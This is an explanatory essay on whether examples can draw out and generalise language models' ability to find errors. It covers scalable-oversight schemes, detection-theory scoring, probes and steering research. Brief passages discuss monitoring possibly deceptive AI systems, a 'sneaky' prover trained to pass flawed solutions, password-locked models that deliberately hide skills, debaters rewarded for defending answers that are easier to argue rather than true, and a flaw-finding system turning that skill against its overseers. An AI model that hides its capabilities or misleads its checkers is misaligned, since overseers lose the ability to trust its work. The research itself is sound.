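# Can Error-Finding Be Drawn Out of Language Models with Examples, and Does It Transfer to New Domains?

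## The question, and what it means to identify an error

Error identification means finding mistakes in a piece of reasoning, a text or a program, as teachers do when marking homework and referees do when reading a manuscript. Researchers now also use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find mistakes, partly because these models produce more text and code than people can check.

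A language model learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions. When answering a hard question, a current model usually writes out intermediate steps first, which researchers call a trace. One bad step can make the answer wrong, but a reader can inspect the trace for errors. That reader may be a person or a critic, which is a model prompted or trained to point out errors in an output.

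Examples can change how a critic works through few-shot prompting or fine-tuning. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few worked examples, such as three flawed proofs with the flaw marked in each, into the prompt before the new case. This doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input, so the examples affect only that conversation. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, either on examples or with rewards for doing a task well, and the change lasts.

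Either method might teach the model something new, or it might only bring out an ability the model already had. Researchers call the latter elicitation, and they call an ability latent if the model has it but does not show it under ordinary prompting. Error-finding may be latent, since language models often miss errors that they seem able to recognise when asked in a different way.

### Where the question comes from

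Gabriel Recchia, a researcher at Modulo Research, posed this as an open question in his 2024 essay *Should we just be building more datasets?* He starts from the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that general methods using ever more computation tend to beat methods that specialists tailor to one field. He argues that for most tasks, at least for a while, a general method plus some specialist work beats the general method alone. His example is the chess computer Deep Blue, which combined massive search with a large stock of human chess knowledge. He considers fine-tuning or prompting a model with well-chosen examples to be the same sort of specialist work.

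Recchia thinks it fairly safe to assume that examples help with narrow expert tasks. Experts who collected good material on the hippocampus could probably get a model to propose better hypotheses about it than the model would with no examples. He does not know whether the benefit stays narrow, or whether a model that had seen good hypotheses from several sciences would become better at proposing hypotheses in general. He then asks the same question about a group of skills that a system would need if its main job were to monitor other, possibly deceptive, systems.

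He names three of these skills in his question. The first is spotting outright errors, meaning false statements and invalid steps. The second is detecting misleading arguments, which contain no false statement but still mislead the reader, for instance by reporting only the facts that favour a conclusion. The third is noticing accumulated error, which means recognising that an argument has gone wrong somewhere, perhaps because its early and late claims have contradictory implications, without being able to point to the faulty claim. Recchia's longer list also includes foreseeing a plan's harmful side effects, but that skill concerns the plan's consequences more than the soundness of an argument. He asks whether the three are latent skills that can be "reliably elicited by providing enough examples" drawn from several domains, and how well the result generalises. At the time, he thought the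 question was unanswered but could be answered by experiment.

The essay is undated, but its contest history places it in the summer and early autumn of 2024. Recchia wrote it for a contest that Owen Cotton-Barratt announced with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The announcement, *Essay competition on the automation of wisdom and philosophy*, gave a deadline of 14 July 2024. According to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, the essay won one of the four top prizes, worth $3,000, in a field of 90 entries, and the organisers let winners revise their texts before the results came out. The results were out by 31 October 2024, when Chris Leong posted *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion* as part of another prize-winning entry.

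The judges liked the essay, with reservations. Bradford Saad, a philosopher, thought it plausible that suitable datasets would improve the relevant skills, and called the proposal sensible and worth making. Linh Chi Nguyen objected that the submitted version never analysed whether additional training data helps in this area. Her objection is central because the essay proposes research but reports no results. In outline, Recchia proposes to collect many datasets of correctly identified errors across a wide range of domains, use some of them to build a fine-tuning set or a long prompt, and test whether the model gets better at finding errors in domains that the examples left out.

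### Why oversight of AI depends on it

Recchia's interest in these skills comes from scalable oversight, the search for ways people can check AI systems whose work they could not evaluate unaided. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), which presents datasets of flawed solutions with expert annotations, describes three families of proposals for doing this. All of them fail if no participant can find the mistake.

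In critique, a model writes comments on another model's output, and a human or AI evaluator reads them before judging the output. In an early success, Saunders and colleagues (2022) showed people model-written critiques alongside summaries of texts, and the readers found about 50% more flaws than they had found alone. But Recchia and colleagues point out that these tasks were simple compared with problems where spotting a flaw takes expertise and the range of possible flaws is open-ended.

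Debate puts two models against each other in front of a judge who is less capable than either. The hope is that refuting a false claim is easier than convincing the judge of one, so the honest side has the advantage and the best strategy tends towards honesty. But this helps only if the honest debater can find the errors in the other side's case. If one debater presents a proof with an invalid ninth step and neither the opponent nor the judge notices, that debater wins.

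In a prover-verifier game, a powerful, untrusted model produces a solution and a weaker, trusted one checks it. Designers want the game to guarantee that a suitable prover can always convince the verifier of a correct answer, and that no prover can convince it of an incorrect one. The second guarantee requires the verifier to identify errors even when the prover is adversarial. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained verifiers on grade-school mathematics against a "sneaky" prover rewarded for flawed solutions.

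According to Recchia and colleagues, most studies in this area measure whether the judge reached the right verdict on a solution, but few check whether it rejected a bad solution because of the actual error. This is largely because accurate labels are expensive, as experts must read long solutions line by line to produce them. The omission matters because a judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, a judge that has learned to reject untidy solutions will score well if the wrong solutions in the test happen to be untidy, but it will fail without warning on a polished solution that is wrong.

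Oversight also explains why the question includes transfer to new domains. People most want AI critics for work they cannot judge themselves, but nobody can supply examples with trustworthy labels in those areas, so a critic has to rely on what it learned in other domains. Recchia worries that a model might be very good at finding errors in mathematics and logic, but that this skill might transfer poorly to hard problems in philosophy or economics. He wants to know whether this happens before anyone puts much trust in a model's criticism of its own work on such topics. Of the datasets he surveyed in 2024, only two had annotations of errors in arguments that run from premises to a conclusion, and they covered mathematics and logic.

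### Three premises

The claim that examples can draw a general error-finding skill out of a model has three premises: the model already has the skill (latency), examples bring it out (elicitation), and the skill is not limited to the domains the examples came from (transfer). Different results would count against each premise.

The premise that the skill is latent in the model is the hardest to refute. Evidence for it would be a model that misses an error under one wording of the request but finds it under another, or whose internal activations distinguish flawed work from sound work when its written answer does not. Evidence against it would be a model that fails on some class of errors under every prompt tried, shows no such internal signs, and improves only slowly with more training data. Even this would not disprove the premise, because an untried prompt might work. A workable version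 of the premise therefore has to limit how many examples it can take to bring out the skill, perhaps to a dozen or a few hundred, but not a million.

Recchia writes that if a dataset on accumulated error improved a model's planning in general, "eliciting a latent capability" might no longer be the right description, and the training could be adding a new ability. The distinction also matters for safety, because a system that is good at finding flaws in arguments could use that skill against the people who oversee it. Recchia tentatively answers that if simple prompting or fine-tuning is enough to bring the skill out, much of the risk is already present in the model, and overseers may as well have the benefit. That reasoning doesn't apply where the training creates the skill from nothing.

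A critic may do better with five examples than with a bare question only because the examples signal that there could be a mistake. To test elicitation, an experimenter should therefore check that the examples beat a plain instruction to look for errors. They should also beat the same examples with the verdicts scrambled, so that sound work is labeled "flawed" and flawed work "sound". If the scrambled examples help just as much, the benefit comes from the prompt's format or the hint that there may be errors, and not from the demonstrations of good error-finding. The examples may also just make the critic more likely to report errors, whether or not there are any, which takes some arithmetic to detect and is discussed below.

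Transfer fails if the gain disappears in held-out domains, meaning domains absent from the examples or fine-tuning data. These domains are not entirely new to a language model, which has been trained on text about nearly every subject. A critic that has seen marked errors in algebra and then does better on geometry proofs shows near transfer, because the format is the same and the errors are similar. If it also does better on a medical case report in which the physician has overlooked a drug interaction, the transfer is far, because the subject, format and kind of error have all changed. Oversight requires far transfer. A useful yardstick is the gain from examples in the target domain itself. A small gain from other domains' examples suggests weak transfer if target-domain examples help greatly, but not if they help just as little.

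Asking whether error-finding transfers assumes that it is one skill rather than several unrelated habits. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors in scientific papers, offers a small piece of evidence. It ranks five models by their estimated ability to identify errors of different types. GPT 5 came first and Gemini 2.5 Pro last both for faulty assumptions and for faults in algorithms or proofs, while the three models in between changed places. A single underlying ability would produce a stable order like this, but so would differences in general competence, without any special skill of error-finding. The ranking is also uncertain. For faulty assumptions, GPT 5's estimate was 1.68, with a 95% interval from 1.19 to 2.31, and the other four models' estimates all lie within that interval or within 0.01 of its lower end.

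Some of these premises could hold without the others. If latency and elicitation hold but transfer does not, every field would need its own examples, and the method would be of little use where nobody can write them. Transfer could also hold without latency if training builds a new, general skill. That would help overseers, but it would also raise the worry about added capability that Recchia mentions.

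### Detection, location and explanation

Researchers use "finding an error" for several achievements of very different difficulty. A short piece of algebra is enough to tell them apart. Someone has to solve 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 and writes:

1. 3x − 2 = 2x + 5
2. 3x = 2x + 7
3. x = 7

The correct answer is 11. Multiplying out the bracket gives 3x − 6, not 3x − 2, so 3x − 6 = 2x + 5 and x = 11.

Detection means saying that an error exists. A critic that replies "this solution is wrong" has detected the error. It can do this without reading the steps, for instance by substituting 7 into the original equation and getting 15 on one side and 19 on the other.

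Locating an error means saying where it first occurs, which here is step 1. Steps 2 and 3 each follow correctly from the step before. A critic that blames step 3 because x is not 7 has therefore put the error in the wrong place, even though its claim about x is true.

Explanation means saying what is wrong with the step, in this case that the 3 has to multiply the 2 as well as the x. A critic can pick the right step and still explain the error incorrectly. If it says that the minus sign in step 1 should have been a plus, the equation becomes 3x + 2 = 2x + 5, and the answer changes from 7 to 3, which is also wrong.

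Scores on these tasks can't be compared directly because the chance of guessing correctly differs. If half the solutions are flawed, a random guess about whether a solution contains an error is right half the time. A random guess at the error's location is right one time in three on this trace and one time in twenty on a twenty-step trace. Locating 60% of errors in long traces is therefore much harder than getting 60% of yes-or-no verdicts right on a balanced set. A correct explanation is very hard to guess, but it needs a grader, often another model, which can be wrong.

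Some benchmarks build part of the distinction into their scoring. *Mis-prompt* (2025), which tests how models respond to prompts that contain mistakes, uses separate yes-or-no labels for whether a response tries to identify an error and whether it identifies the right one. It also labels attempts at correction separately from their accuracy. A model that objects to everything would score perfectly on attempts to identify errors but badly on accuracy.

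Locating an error also assumes that there is a definite first bad step. The assumption works well in mathematics, where Lightman and colleagues built PRM800K, a collection of 800,000 human judgements on single steps of model-written solutions. Recchia doubts that it works as well elsewhere. An annotator may have to choose between a claim that is sound but badly worded and one that is technically correct but leads to a serious mistake later. For example, an economist might write that wages rose by 4% last year, not mention that prices rose by 6%, and conclude a page later that workers could afford more. Because the sentence about wages is true but leads to a false conclusion, two careful annotators could easily mark different places, and a critic that agreed with one of them would lose marks when graded against the other.

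Explanation can also lag behind detection because a model may rely on patterns it cannot put into words. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues imagine a debater that must argue for the most likely next word of an unfinished document. The model may pick the best word by weighing many such patterns. If another word is easier to defend before a judge, debate training may reward the model for arguing for that one instead. The researchers expect this problem wherever a model's pattern recognition is better than its explicit reasoning. Similarly, a model may recognize that an argument is bad but be unable to explain why persuasively, and the judge in a debate sees only the model's explanation.

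### Recall, false alarms and precision

Three numbers describe how well a critic handles both flawed and sound work. Recall, or the hit rate, is the share of flawed items that the critic reports as flawed. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that it reports as flawed. Precision is the share of the items it reports as flawed that are actually flawed.

Precision depends heavily on how common errors are, so a critic with a decent recall and false-alarm rate can still be wrong in most of its reports. Suppose a company has 1,000 pieces of work to check, 5% of them flawed, and uses a critic with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. The critic correctly reports 40 of the 50 flawed pieces and wrongly reports 95 of the 950 sound ones. Only 40 of its 135 reports are right, so its precision is about 30%, and reviewers look for nonexistent errors in the other 95 pieces.

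In symbols, with p for the share of items that are flawed, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

The same critic would have a precision of 89% on a test set in which half the items are flawed. Researchers often build test sets with about that proportion because they want to study flawed items, and the published precision can then mislead anyone who plans to use the critic on ordinary work. At the same recall, even 50% precision on the company's 1,000 pieces would require cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 4%, and 90% precision would require a rate below 0.5%.

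Plain accuracy is an even worse guide, because the critic in this example gives the right verdict on 895 of 1,000 pieces, while a critic that never reports an error would be right on 950.

The share of useful reports also depends on what counts as a hit. If the critic points to the right step in 25 of its 40 correct reports, a reviewer who needs the location gets 25 useful reports out of 135, fewer than one in five.

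### Sensitivity and threshold

A critic that reports errors more often tends to have both higher recall and more false alarms. When adding examples to a prompt raises recall, an experimenter needs to know whether the critic has become better at telling flawed work from sound work or has only lowered its threshold for reporting errors. Detection theory, which engineers and psychologists have long used for problems such as spotting a faint signal in noise, separates these two effects.

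The theory pictures the critic as giving each item a degree of suspicion. Flawed items get higher values on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. The critic reports every item whose suspicion passes a certain level. That level is its threshold, and a low threshold means frequent reports. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages of the two groups, and it does not depend on where the threshold lies. (Statisticians also use "sensitivity" as another name for recall, which is a different quantity.)

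If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, the sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "dee-prime", comes straight from the two observed rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(75%) is about 0.67 and z(5%) is about −1.64. A critic that flags flawed and sound items at the same rate has a d′ of 0, however many errors it catches.

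A critic might catch 40% of errors with a 5% false-alarm rate, then catch 75% when given examples in the prompt. The table shows two possible false-alarm rates for the critic with examples, along with balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on flawed items and its accuracy on sound items. The last column assumes, as before, that 5% of the work is flawed.

| | Hits | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | d′ | Precision |
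|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 40% | 5% | 67.5% | 1.39 | 30% |
| With examples, lower threshold | 75% | 24% | 75.5% | 1.38 | 14% |
| With examples, higher sensitivity | 75% | 5% | 85% | 2.32 | 44% |

In the middle row, the critic is no better than before at telling flawed work from sound work, since d′ has hardly moved from 1.39. It has only lowered its threshold for calling work flawed. This nearly doubles its hits and raises balanced accuracy by eight points, which a paper could fairly report as an improvement, but it also halves precision on ordinary work. Moving the threshold further would not help, because with a d′ of 1.39 balanced accuracy cannot exceed about 76%, and the middle row is already there. Only in the bottom row has the critic become better at telling flawed work from sound work.

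Whether lowering a critic's threshold for reporting errors counts as elicitation depends partly on what one hoped to elicit. A critic that distinguishes flawed from sound work fairly well but almost never reports an error has a latent ability in a useful sense, and anything that gets it to report more will make some of that ability available. But a sentence in the prompt asking it to be stricter might work as well as examples. The stronger reading of Recchia's question is whether examples of good error-finding make a model a better judge of arguments, and that would require d′ to rise.

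Examples can easily and unintentionally shift a model's threshold for reporting an error. If all five demonstrations in a prompt contain an error, the prompt also suggests that nearly everything does, and the model may report one in the sixth item even if it is sound. Mixing sound work into the demonstrations reduces this risk. The test items also need to include both sound and flawed work, because flawed work alone gives a hit rate but no false-alarm rate, and computing d′ requires both.

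When suspicion varies more widely among flawed items than among sound ones, d′ changes somewhat as the threshold moves, so a small difference between two d′ values means little. The formula also gives no finite value when the hit rate is 100% or the false-alarm rate is 0%. If a critic gives a graded score instead of a yes or no, experimenters can avoid most of these problems by plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold only moves the critic along its curve, while greater sensitivity raises the curve.

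## Signs that models register errors they do not report

A model may process flawed text differently from sound text even when its written reply doesn't mention the error. As a language model reads or writes, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment, and researchers can record them. If the activations after a false step differ systematically from those after a valid one, the model has in some sense registered the error. How far this supports the premise that error identification is latent depends on what "latent" means.

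### Readable, usable and recoverable

An error is readable if a simple classifier can tell flawed work from sound work using only the model's activations. It is usable if the model's later computation draws on that difference in producing its output. The skill of identifying errors is recoverable if a short prompt or a little fine-tuning gets the model to report errors it did not report before. Recchia's proposal uses examples to bring out this skill, so it needs the skill to be recoverable.

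Even if a classifier can detect an error from a model's activations, the model may not be able to use that information. Activations must carry a good deal of information about the text so far for the model to continue it sensibly, and a powerful enough classifier could use that information to work out an error that the model itself had not registered. Researchers guard against this by keeping the classifier simple, but even a difference that a simple classifier picks up may play no part in the model's later computation.

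Even when a model contains a readable signal of an error, a few examples may not get it to report the error, let alone explain it. A prompt can also draw out error-finding where there was no readable signal beforehand, if it triggers a check that the model would not otherwise have run.

### Skills that researchers hid themselves

A failed attempt to bring out a skill in a model is hard to interpret, because usually nobody knows in advance whether the model has the skill. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding skills on purpose. They say a model possesses a skill if it performs well under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not supply the skill. For example, a reasonable prompt can ask for a translation in the manner of a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English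 dictionary.

To hide a skill, researchers collected good answers from a strong model and poor ones from a much weaker model. They then trained a model as large as the strong one to give the good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate the poor ones when it did not. They fine-tuned this locked model on demonstrations of the task, without the password, and measured how much of the hidden skill returned. On tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations.

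In one task, the locked model saw a faulty program and had to explain the fault. Greenblatt and colleagues created 3,726 usable cases by having GPT-4 insert a fault into programs it had written and explain why the new version was wrong. The locked model's explanation counted as correct if it was close enough in meaning to GPT-4's, as measured by a separate model that turns texts into numbers for comparison. Every program had a fault, so the task can't measure how often the model would report faults in correct programs.

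When the demonstrations were GPT-4's explanations, performance rose quickly but levelled off well below what the password unlocked. When they were the strong model's own explanations, performance came very close to the full level. The skill was therefore recoverable, but apparently only with demonstrations that the model could readily imitate. This complicates Recchia's proposal, because a model may find expert annotations as hard to imitate as GPT-4's explanations, and a disappointing result with them would not show that the model lacked the skill.

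Few-shot prompting can fail where fine-tuning works, as it did on the multiple-choice task. The researchers had trained the model to answer badly without the password even when the prompt contained a correctly answered example, but fine-tuning still recovered most of the performance.

Greenblatt and colleagues also found that unlocking generalizes. Fine-tuning on one easily distinguishable subset of problems improved performance on other subsets, and it could unlock skills hidden behind a different password. These results give some support for transfer, but locking may teach the model a single behavior, imitating a weaker model, so that any training against the imitation restores all the locked skills. A model that overlooks errors for ordinary reasons may have no single behavior that training could remove in this way.

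### How a probe finds errors in activations

Researchers usually test whether errors are readable by training a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. They run the model on many texts that they have already labelled as flawed or sound, and record the activations at a chosen layer and position, such as the end of each step. They then fit the classifier to these recordings and leave the model's own weights frozen. The most common kind, a linear probe, computes

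score = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each of them and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until flawed texts get positive scores and sound texts negative ones as often as possible. The weights in w define a direction in the space of all possible activations, and the score depends only on how far a text lies along that direction. The researchers then test the probe on new texts.

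Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applied a closely related method to small models trained from scratch on synthetic school mathematics. A program writes each problem as a shuffled list of relations between quantities, such as the number of backpacks in a film studio, and the solution has to compute each quantity after the ones it depends on. The arithmetic is deliberately easy, so the most common mistake is to start computing a quantity too early. The training data contained only correct solutions, and therefore no marked errors.

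The probe predicted whether a named quantity was ready to compute. The researchers specified the quantity by adding its name to the end of the text, and they let training make a small adjustment to the model's input layer. That adjustment makes the probe slightly more flexible than a purely linear one, so they also trained it on a model with random weights as a control. Accuracy was much lower on that model, which suggests that the signal comes from what the original model had learned.

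The probe was right about 99% of the time over all quantities. On the quantities where the model made its first mistake in a solution, the probe correctly read "not ready" in only 57% to 77% of cases, depending on the problem's difficulty and format. The lower figures are more relevant to error identification, because the 99% comes mostly from cases that were easy for the model.

Ye and colleagues drew different lessons from this result in two papers. Part 2.1 emphasises the cases where the probe also reads "ready", and concludes that many mistakes come from a wrong internal estimate rather than the randomness of text generation. Part 2.2, which appeared four weeks later, emphasises the cases where the probe reads "not ready", and concludes that the model often has a sign of the mistake as soon as it has named the quantity. Both readings fit the data. With a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm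 rate of about 1%, d′ would be about 2.6, which is a strong signal despite the missed mistakes.

Part 2.1 also shows that some mistakes are predictable before the model writes its first step. A different probe, applied before the solution began, predicted which quantities the answer required. For the unneeded quantities that the model later computed, this probe was correct only 17% to 49% of the time, and it usually marked them as needed. Someone who knows the correct solution can therefore use the probe to predict these unnecessary steps. However, the activations in these cases represent the unneeded quantity as needed, so they are no evidence that the model registered the mistake.

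### Detecting a mistake and correcting it

To test whether the readable signal was useful, Ye and colleagues ran the probe after each sentence to check whether the quantity the model had just computed was ready. If the probe read "not ready", the program deleted the sentence and had the model write another, up to ten times per solution. This raised the share of correct solutions on one set of hard problems from 78% to 80%.

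The gain was small partly because mistakes are rare, which lowers the probe's precision. If one step in a hundred is wrong, only about 38% of the steps the probe flags are mistakes. The probe also misses 40% of the mistakes, and each of these can spoil the whole solution. Accuracy rose much further when the researchers replaced the probe with a perfect detector, which was possible because a program had generated the problems.

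They then tried to teach the model to correct itself by inserting wrong starts into the training solutions, each followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then by the correct step. When models were trained from the beginning on solutions with wrong starts at up to half of the steps, accuracy on the same hard problems rose from 78% to about 95%, even though the models saw no more text than before and rarely made the inserted kind of mistake themselves.

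Light fine-tuning did not produce this improvement. The researchers took models trained only on flawless solutions and fine-tuned them on the new data with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Accuracy did not improve significantly, and with the smallest additions it fell below the original level. Fine-tuning all of the weights did improve accuracy, but it took as much text as the original training. This suggests that these models had to learn correction as a new skill.

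Detection took much less training. One version of the probe adjusted very few parameters, and another adjusted more but used only 0.25% of the data. Both reached 99% accuracy over all quantities, so the ability to detect this one kind of mistake could be recovered with little training. But the training produced a separate detector that answers one fixed question, which falls short of a model writing "step 4 is wrong" unprompted.

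The models were also tiny by current standards, about the size of the smallest GPT-2 from 2019, and their training data contained no examples of mistakes being corrected. A large modern model's training data includes many corrections, and its developers may have rewarded it for solutions in which it caught its own errors. Light fine-tuning may work better on such a model.

### Silent recovery from planted errors

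In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden error detection in models that write a trace before a separate final answer. They used Qwen3-4B and three larger models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. Because these models seldom make a mistake and then recover from it, the researchers introduced mistakes on purpose.

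For each problem, GPT-5 wrote the beginning of a trace and stopped right after an arithmetic error. The model under test then continued as though it had written the beginning itself. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The planted error was 3 + 4 = 6. The 32-billion-parameter R1 model used this sum in the rest of its trace and concluded that Janet makes $20. In its final answer, it wrote 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct figure of $18, without mentioning the discrepancy.

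The R1 models often recovered silently from a planted error, meaning that they gave a correct final answer after a wrong trace. On GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems, they did this in 55% to 78% of cases and corrected the error openly in fewer than 6%. Silent recovery was also common on the harder MATH500 problems, at 41% to 59%. Qwen3-4B corrected itself openly far more often, in 43% of the GSM8K cases, and recovered silently in 20%.

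Phan and colleagues take this as evidence of a hidden ability to detect errors, and they test two other explanations. The first is that the models had memorised the answers to well-known problems, but the R1 models also recovered silently in about 70% of cases on new problems with different numbers and settings. The second is that the models ignored the trace and solved the problem again. When the researchers removed the question and left only the corrupted trace, silent recovery on GSM8K fell somewhat but remained between 41% and 67% for the R1 models.

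This second test is weaker than it looks, because a model can recover without noticing the error. In the published example, the trace still includes the 3 eggs Janet eats, the 4 she uses for muffins, the subtraction 16 − 6 = 10 and the $2 selling price, so the model has everything it needs for a fresh calculation except a correct sum. If it adds 3 and 4 again, it will get 7 whether or not it has registered that 6 was wrong. Recovery on GSM8K was in fact most frequent when the researchers ended the trace immediately after the planted error, before the model had used the wrong result in later steps.

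The models' own mistakes give less support to the idea of a hidden critic. Without planted errors, models reached a correct answer after a wrong trace in at most 1.9% of GSM8K problems and fewer than 1% of MATH500 problems. These percentages cover all problems, including the large majority where the trace was right. When the 8-billion-parameter model's trace was wrong on GSM8K, it recovered about 11% of the time, and none of the other models did better. With planted errors, the R1 models recovered far more often, at 55% or more.

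The difference may come from how hard the problems are. A planted error such as 3 + 4 = 6 appears in a problem the model can usually solve, so recalculating corrects it. The model's own mistakes cluster in problems that are hard for it, where a second attempt is likely to fail too. This is a serious limit for oversight, because a critic that recovers only from mistakes it would not have made adds little when checking difficult work.

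### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues then looked for a direction in the activations that might correspond to the silent recovery. They ran each model twice on 1,000 GSM8K training questions, once normally and once with a planted error, and used pairs of runs in which both final answers were right but only the normal run had a correct trace. For each run they averaged the activations over the words of the final answer. They then subtracted the average for the normal runs from the average for the planted-error runs:

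v = average(h with planted error) − average(h in normal run)

They call the result the critique vector. The words it makes most likely include "Wait", "however", "wrongly" and "Nope".

A linear probe almost perfectly separated runs without a planted error from runs where the model recovered from one. But the probe may have been responding to the corrupted trace in the planted-error runs, not to the model detecting the error. To test this, the researchers tried the probe on runs where the model had failed to recover. It labelled 64% to 68% of these as recoveries, compared with nearly 99% or more of the real recoveries. The researchers considered 64% to 68% close to the 50% expected from guessing, and took this as a sign that the probe responds to recovery. But a probe that responded only to recovery should have labelled hardly any failures as recoveries, so this one probably responds to the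 corrupted trace as well.

A new probe, trained to separate successful from failed recoveries when both had corrupted traces, also did well, ranking a random success above a random failure in 89% to 99% of GSM8K pairs. However, it uses activations from the final answer, where a recovering model is already writing figures that contradict its trace and a failing model is repeating the trace's figures. The probe may be detecting that contradiction after the model has written it. Activations from just before the answer begins would better test whether the model had already registered the error.

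The steering experiments are stronger evidence, because they change what the model does. Steering adds a multiple of a vector to the activations at one layer while the model runs. Phan and colleagues added or subtracted the critique vector while the models searched written solutions for the first wrong step. They used ProcessBench, which contains mathematical solutions up to Olympiad level, and BIG-Bench Mistake, which covers a range of logical tasks. The table shows accuracy without steering and the change in percentage points with it.

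| Model | ProcessBench | Vector subtracted | Vector added | BIG-Bench Mistake | Vector subtracted | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.7% | −4.2 | +2.5 | 54.3% | −3.8 | +3.6 |
| R1, 8 billion | 40.5% | −1.5 | +2.5 | 25.6% | −5.1 | +7.3 |
| R1, 14 billion | 72.1% | −1.6 | +1.8 | 53.4% | −1.7 | +1.3 |
| R1, 32 billion | 75.7% | −2.7 | +2.2 | 54.9% | −2.8 | +2.3 |

All sixteen changes go in the expected direction. When the researchers instead used the model's input vector for the word "wrong", the effects were small on average and often went in the opposite direction. This suggests that the models make some use of whatever the critique vector represents. The vector also carries over to other material, since it came from school arithmetic and affected performance on Olympiad mathematics and logic. A second vector, derived from MATH500, had larger effects on the bigger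 models. Subtracting it lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 20 points on the Olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench, although adding it raised scores by at most about 5.

Part of the gain may come from a lower threshold for reporting errors. On ProcessBench, adding the vector raised accuracy on flawed solutions by about 5 points but overall accuracy by only about 2. Accuracy on sound solutions sometimes fell, as with Qwen3-4B.

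The benefits for ordinary problem-solving are less clear. Adding the vector raised several scores on standard mathematics tests, left others unchanged, and slightly lowered two. The largest gain on GSM8K was Qwen3-4B's, from 57.7% to 62.9%. This gain is hard to interpret because the same paper reports that the model answers about 96% of GSM8K problems correctly in normal runs.

### Whether one signal covers many tasks

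Examples from a few domains are more likely to improve error-finding elsewhere if errors in different domains affect a model's activations in similar ways. Results from linear probes give some reason to doubt that they do. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) cites work by Azizian and colleagues (2025) in which probes trained on different tasks could learn almost orthogonal directions for correctness, so a probe trained on one task may be of little use on another.

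Probes can fail to transfer because training rewards them for using any difference between right and wrong answers, including accidental ones. The shortest answer is correct 89% of the time in TriviaQA and 96% of the time in HaluEval, two datasets that researchers often use in this area, so a probe could score well on them by detecting length. The 2026 paper excludes both datasets for this reason.

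Their own detector is designed to use less of the information that misleads probes. Each layer of a language model adds to the values in a list of numbers called the residual stream. Subtracting one layer's values from the next layer's shows what changed and removes much of what stayed the same, such as the wording of the answer. An earlier detector by Damirchi and colleagues (2026) used only these differences. The new one adds two restricted views of the residual stream itself. The first replaces the model's state at the end of the answer with the nearest of 128 learned reference points, which gives a rough location. The second records the stream's direction at six layers, without its magnitude. A small network combines the differences and the two views into a score, and the detector picks the answer with the highest score.

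The team trained each detector on one multiple-choice benchmark and tested it on seven others. The questions covered school science and everyday situations, and the test benchmarks also covered academic subjects. The table shows the share of questions each method answered correctly using activations from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training benchmark | Linear probe, same benchmark | Linear probe, other benchmarks | New detector, same benchmark | New detector, other benchmarks |
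|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 69.0% | 64.1% | 74.2% | 75.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 84.6% | 64.0% | 89.5% | 73.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 79.8% | 56.0% | 89.8% | 70.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.5% | 58.1% | 76.8% | 72.7% |
| Social IQa | 64.5% | 55.3% | 67.8% | 72.0% |
| HellaSwag | 86.4% | 45.6% | 93.4% | 66.7% |

The new detector beats the linear probe on unseen benchmarks by 10 to 21 points. Because the benchmarks differ in difficulty, the fairest way to measure transfer is to compare scores on the same benchmark after training on it and after training on others. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of an event, detectors trained on HellaSwag score 93.4%, and those trained on the other five benchmarks average 76.5%. The linear probe scores 86.4% and 51.5% in the same two cases, and guessing would score 25%. Some of the signal is therefore common to these tasks,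 and linear probes transfer poorly partly because of how they extract it.

The team also tested the detectors on factual errors, without further training. In the three FACTOR sets, each wrong option changes a single fact in a correct text. In VitaminC, the task is to judge whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. Averaged over the three training benchmarks that had transferred best, the new detector scored between 52% and 70% on these four sets and beat the linear probe on each.

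However, a much simpler method beat the detector on FACTOR. The team used Llama to compute the probability of each answer, word by word, and picked the most probable one. This needs no probe and no training, since a language model produces these probabilities anyway. It outscored the detector by 6.0 points on encyclopaedia text, 14.1 on news and 5.1 on expert text. Changing one fact in a fluent passage tends to make the passage less probable, so the model's ordinary output already distinguishes many of these errors. Successful transfer from reasoning to FACTOR is therefore weak evidence for a hidden signal of correctness, because the detector may partly be registering how plausible a text is.

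On the reasoning benchmarks, the detector averaged 73.1% and the model's probabilities 55.1%, so the activations there held information that the probabilities did not reflect. But the probability method rates each answer separately. Showing the model all the options and asking it to choose would be a harder comparison for the detector, and closer to how people use these models. On VitaminC, the detector led the probabilities by only 2 points, and only when it was trained on two of the three training benchmarks.

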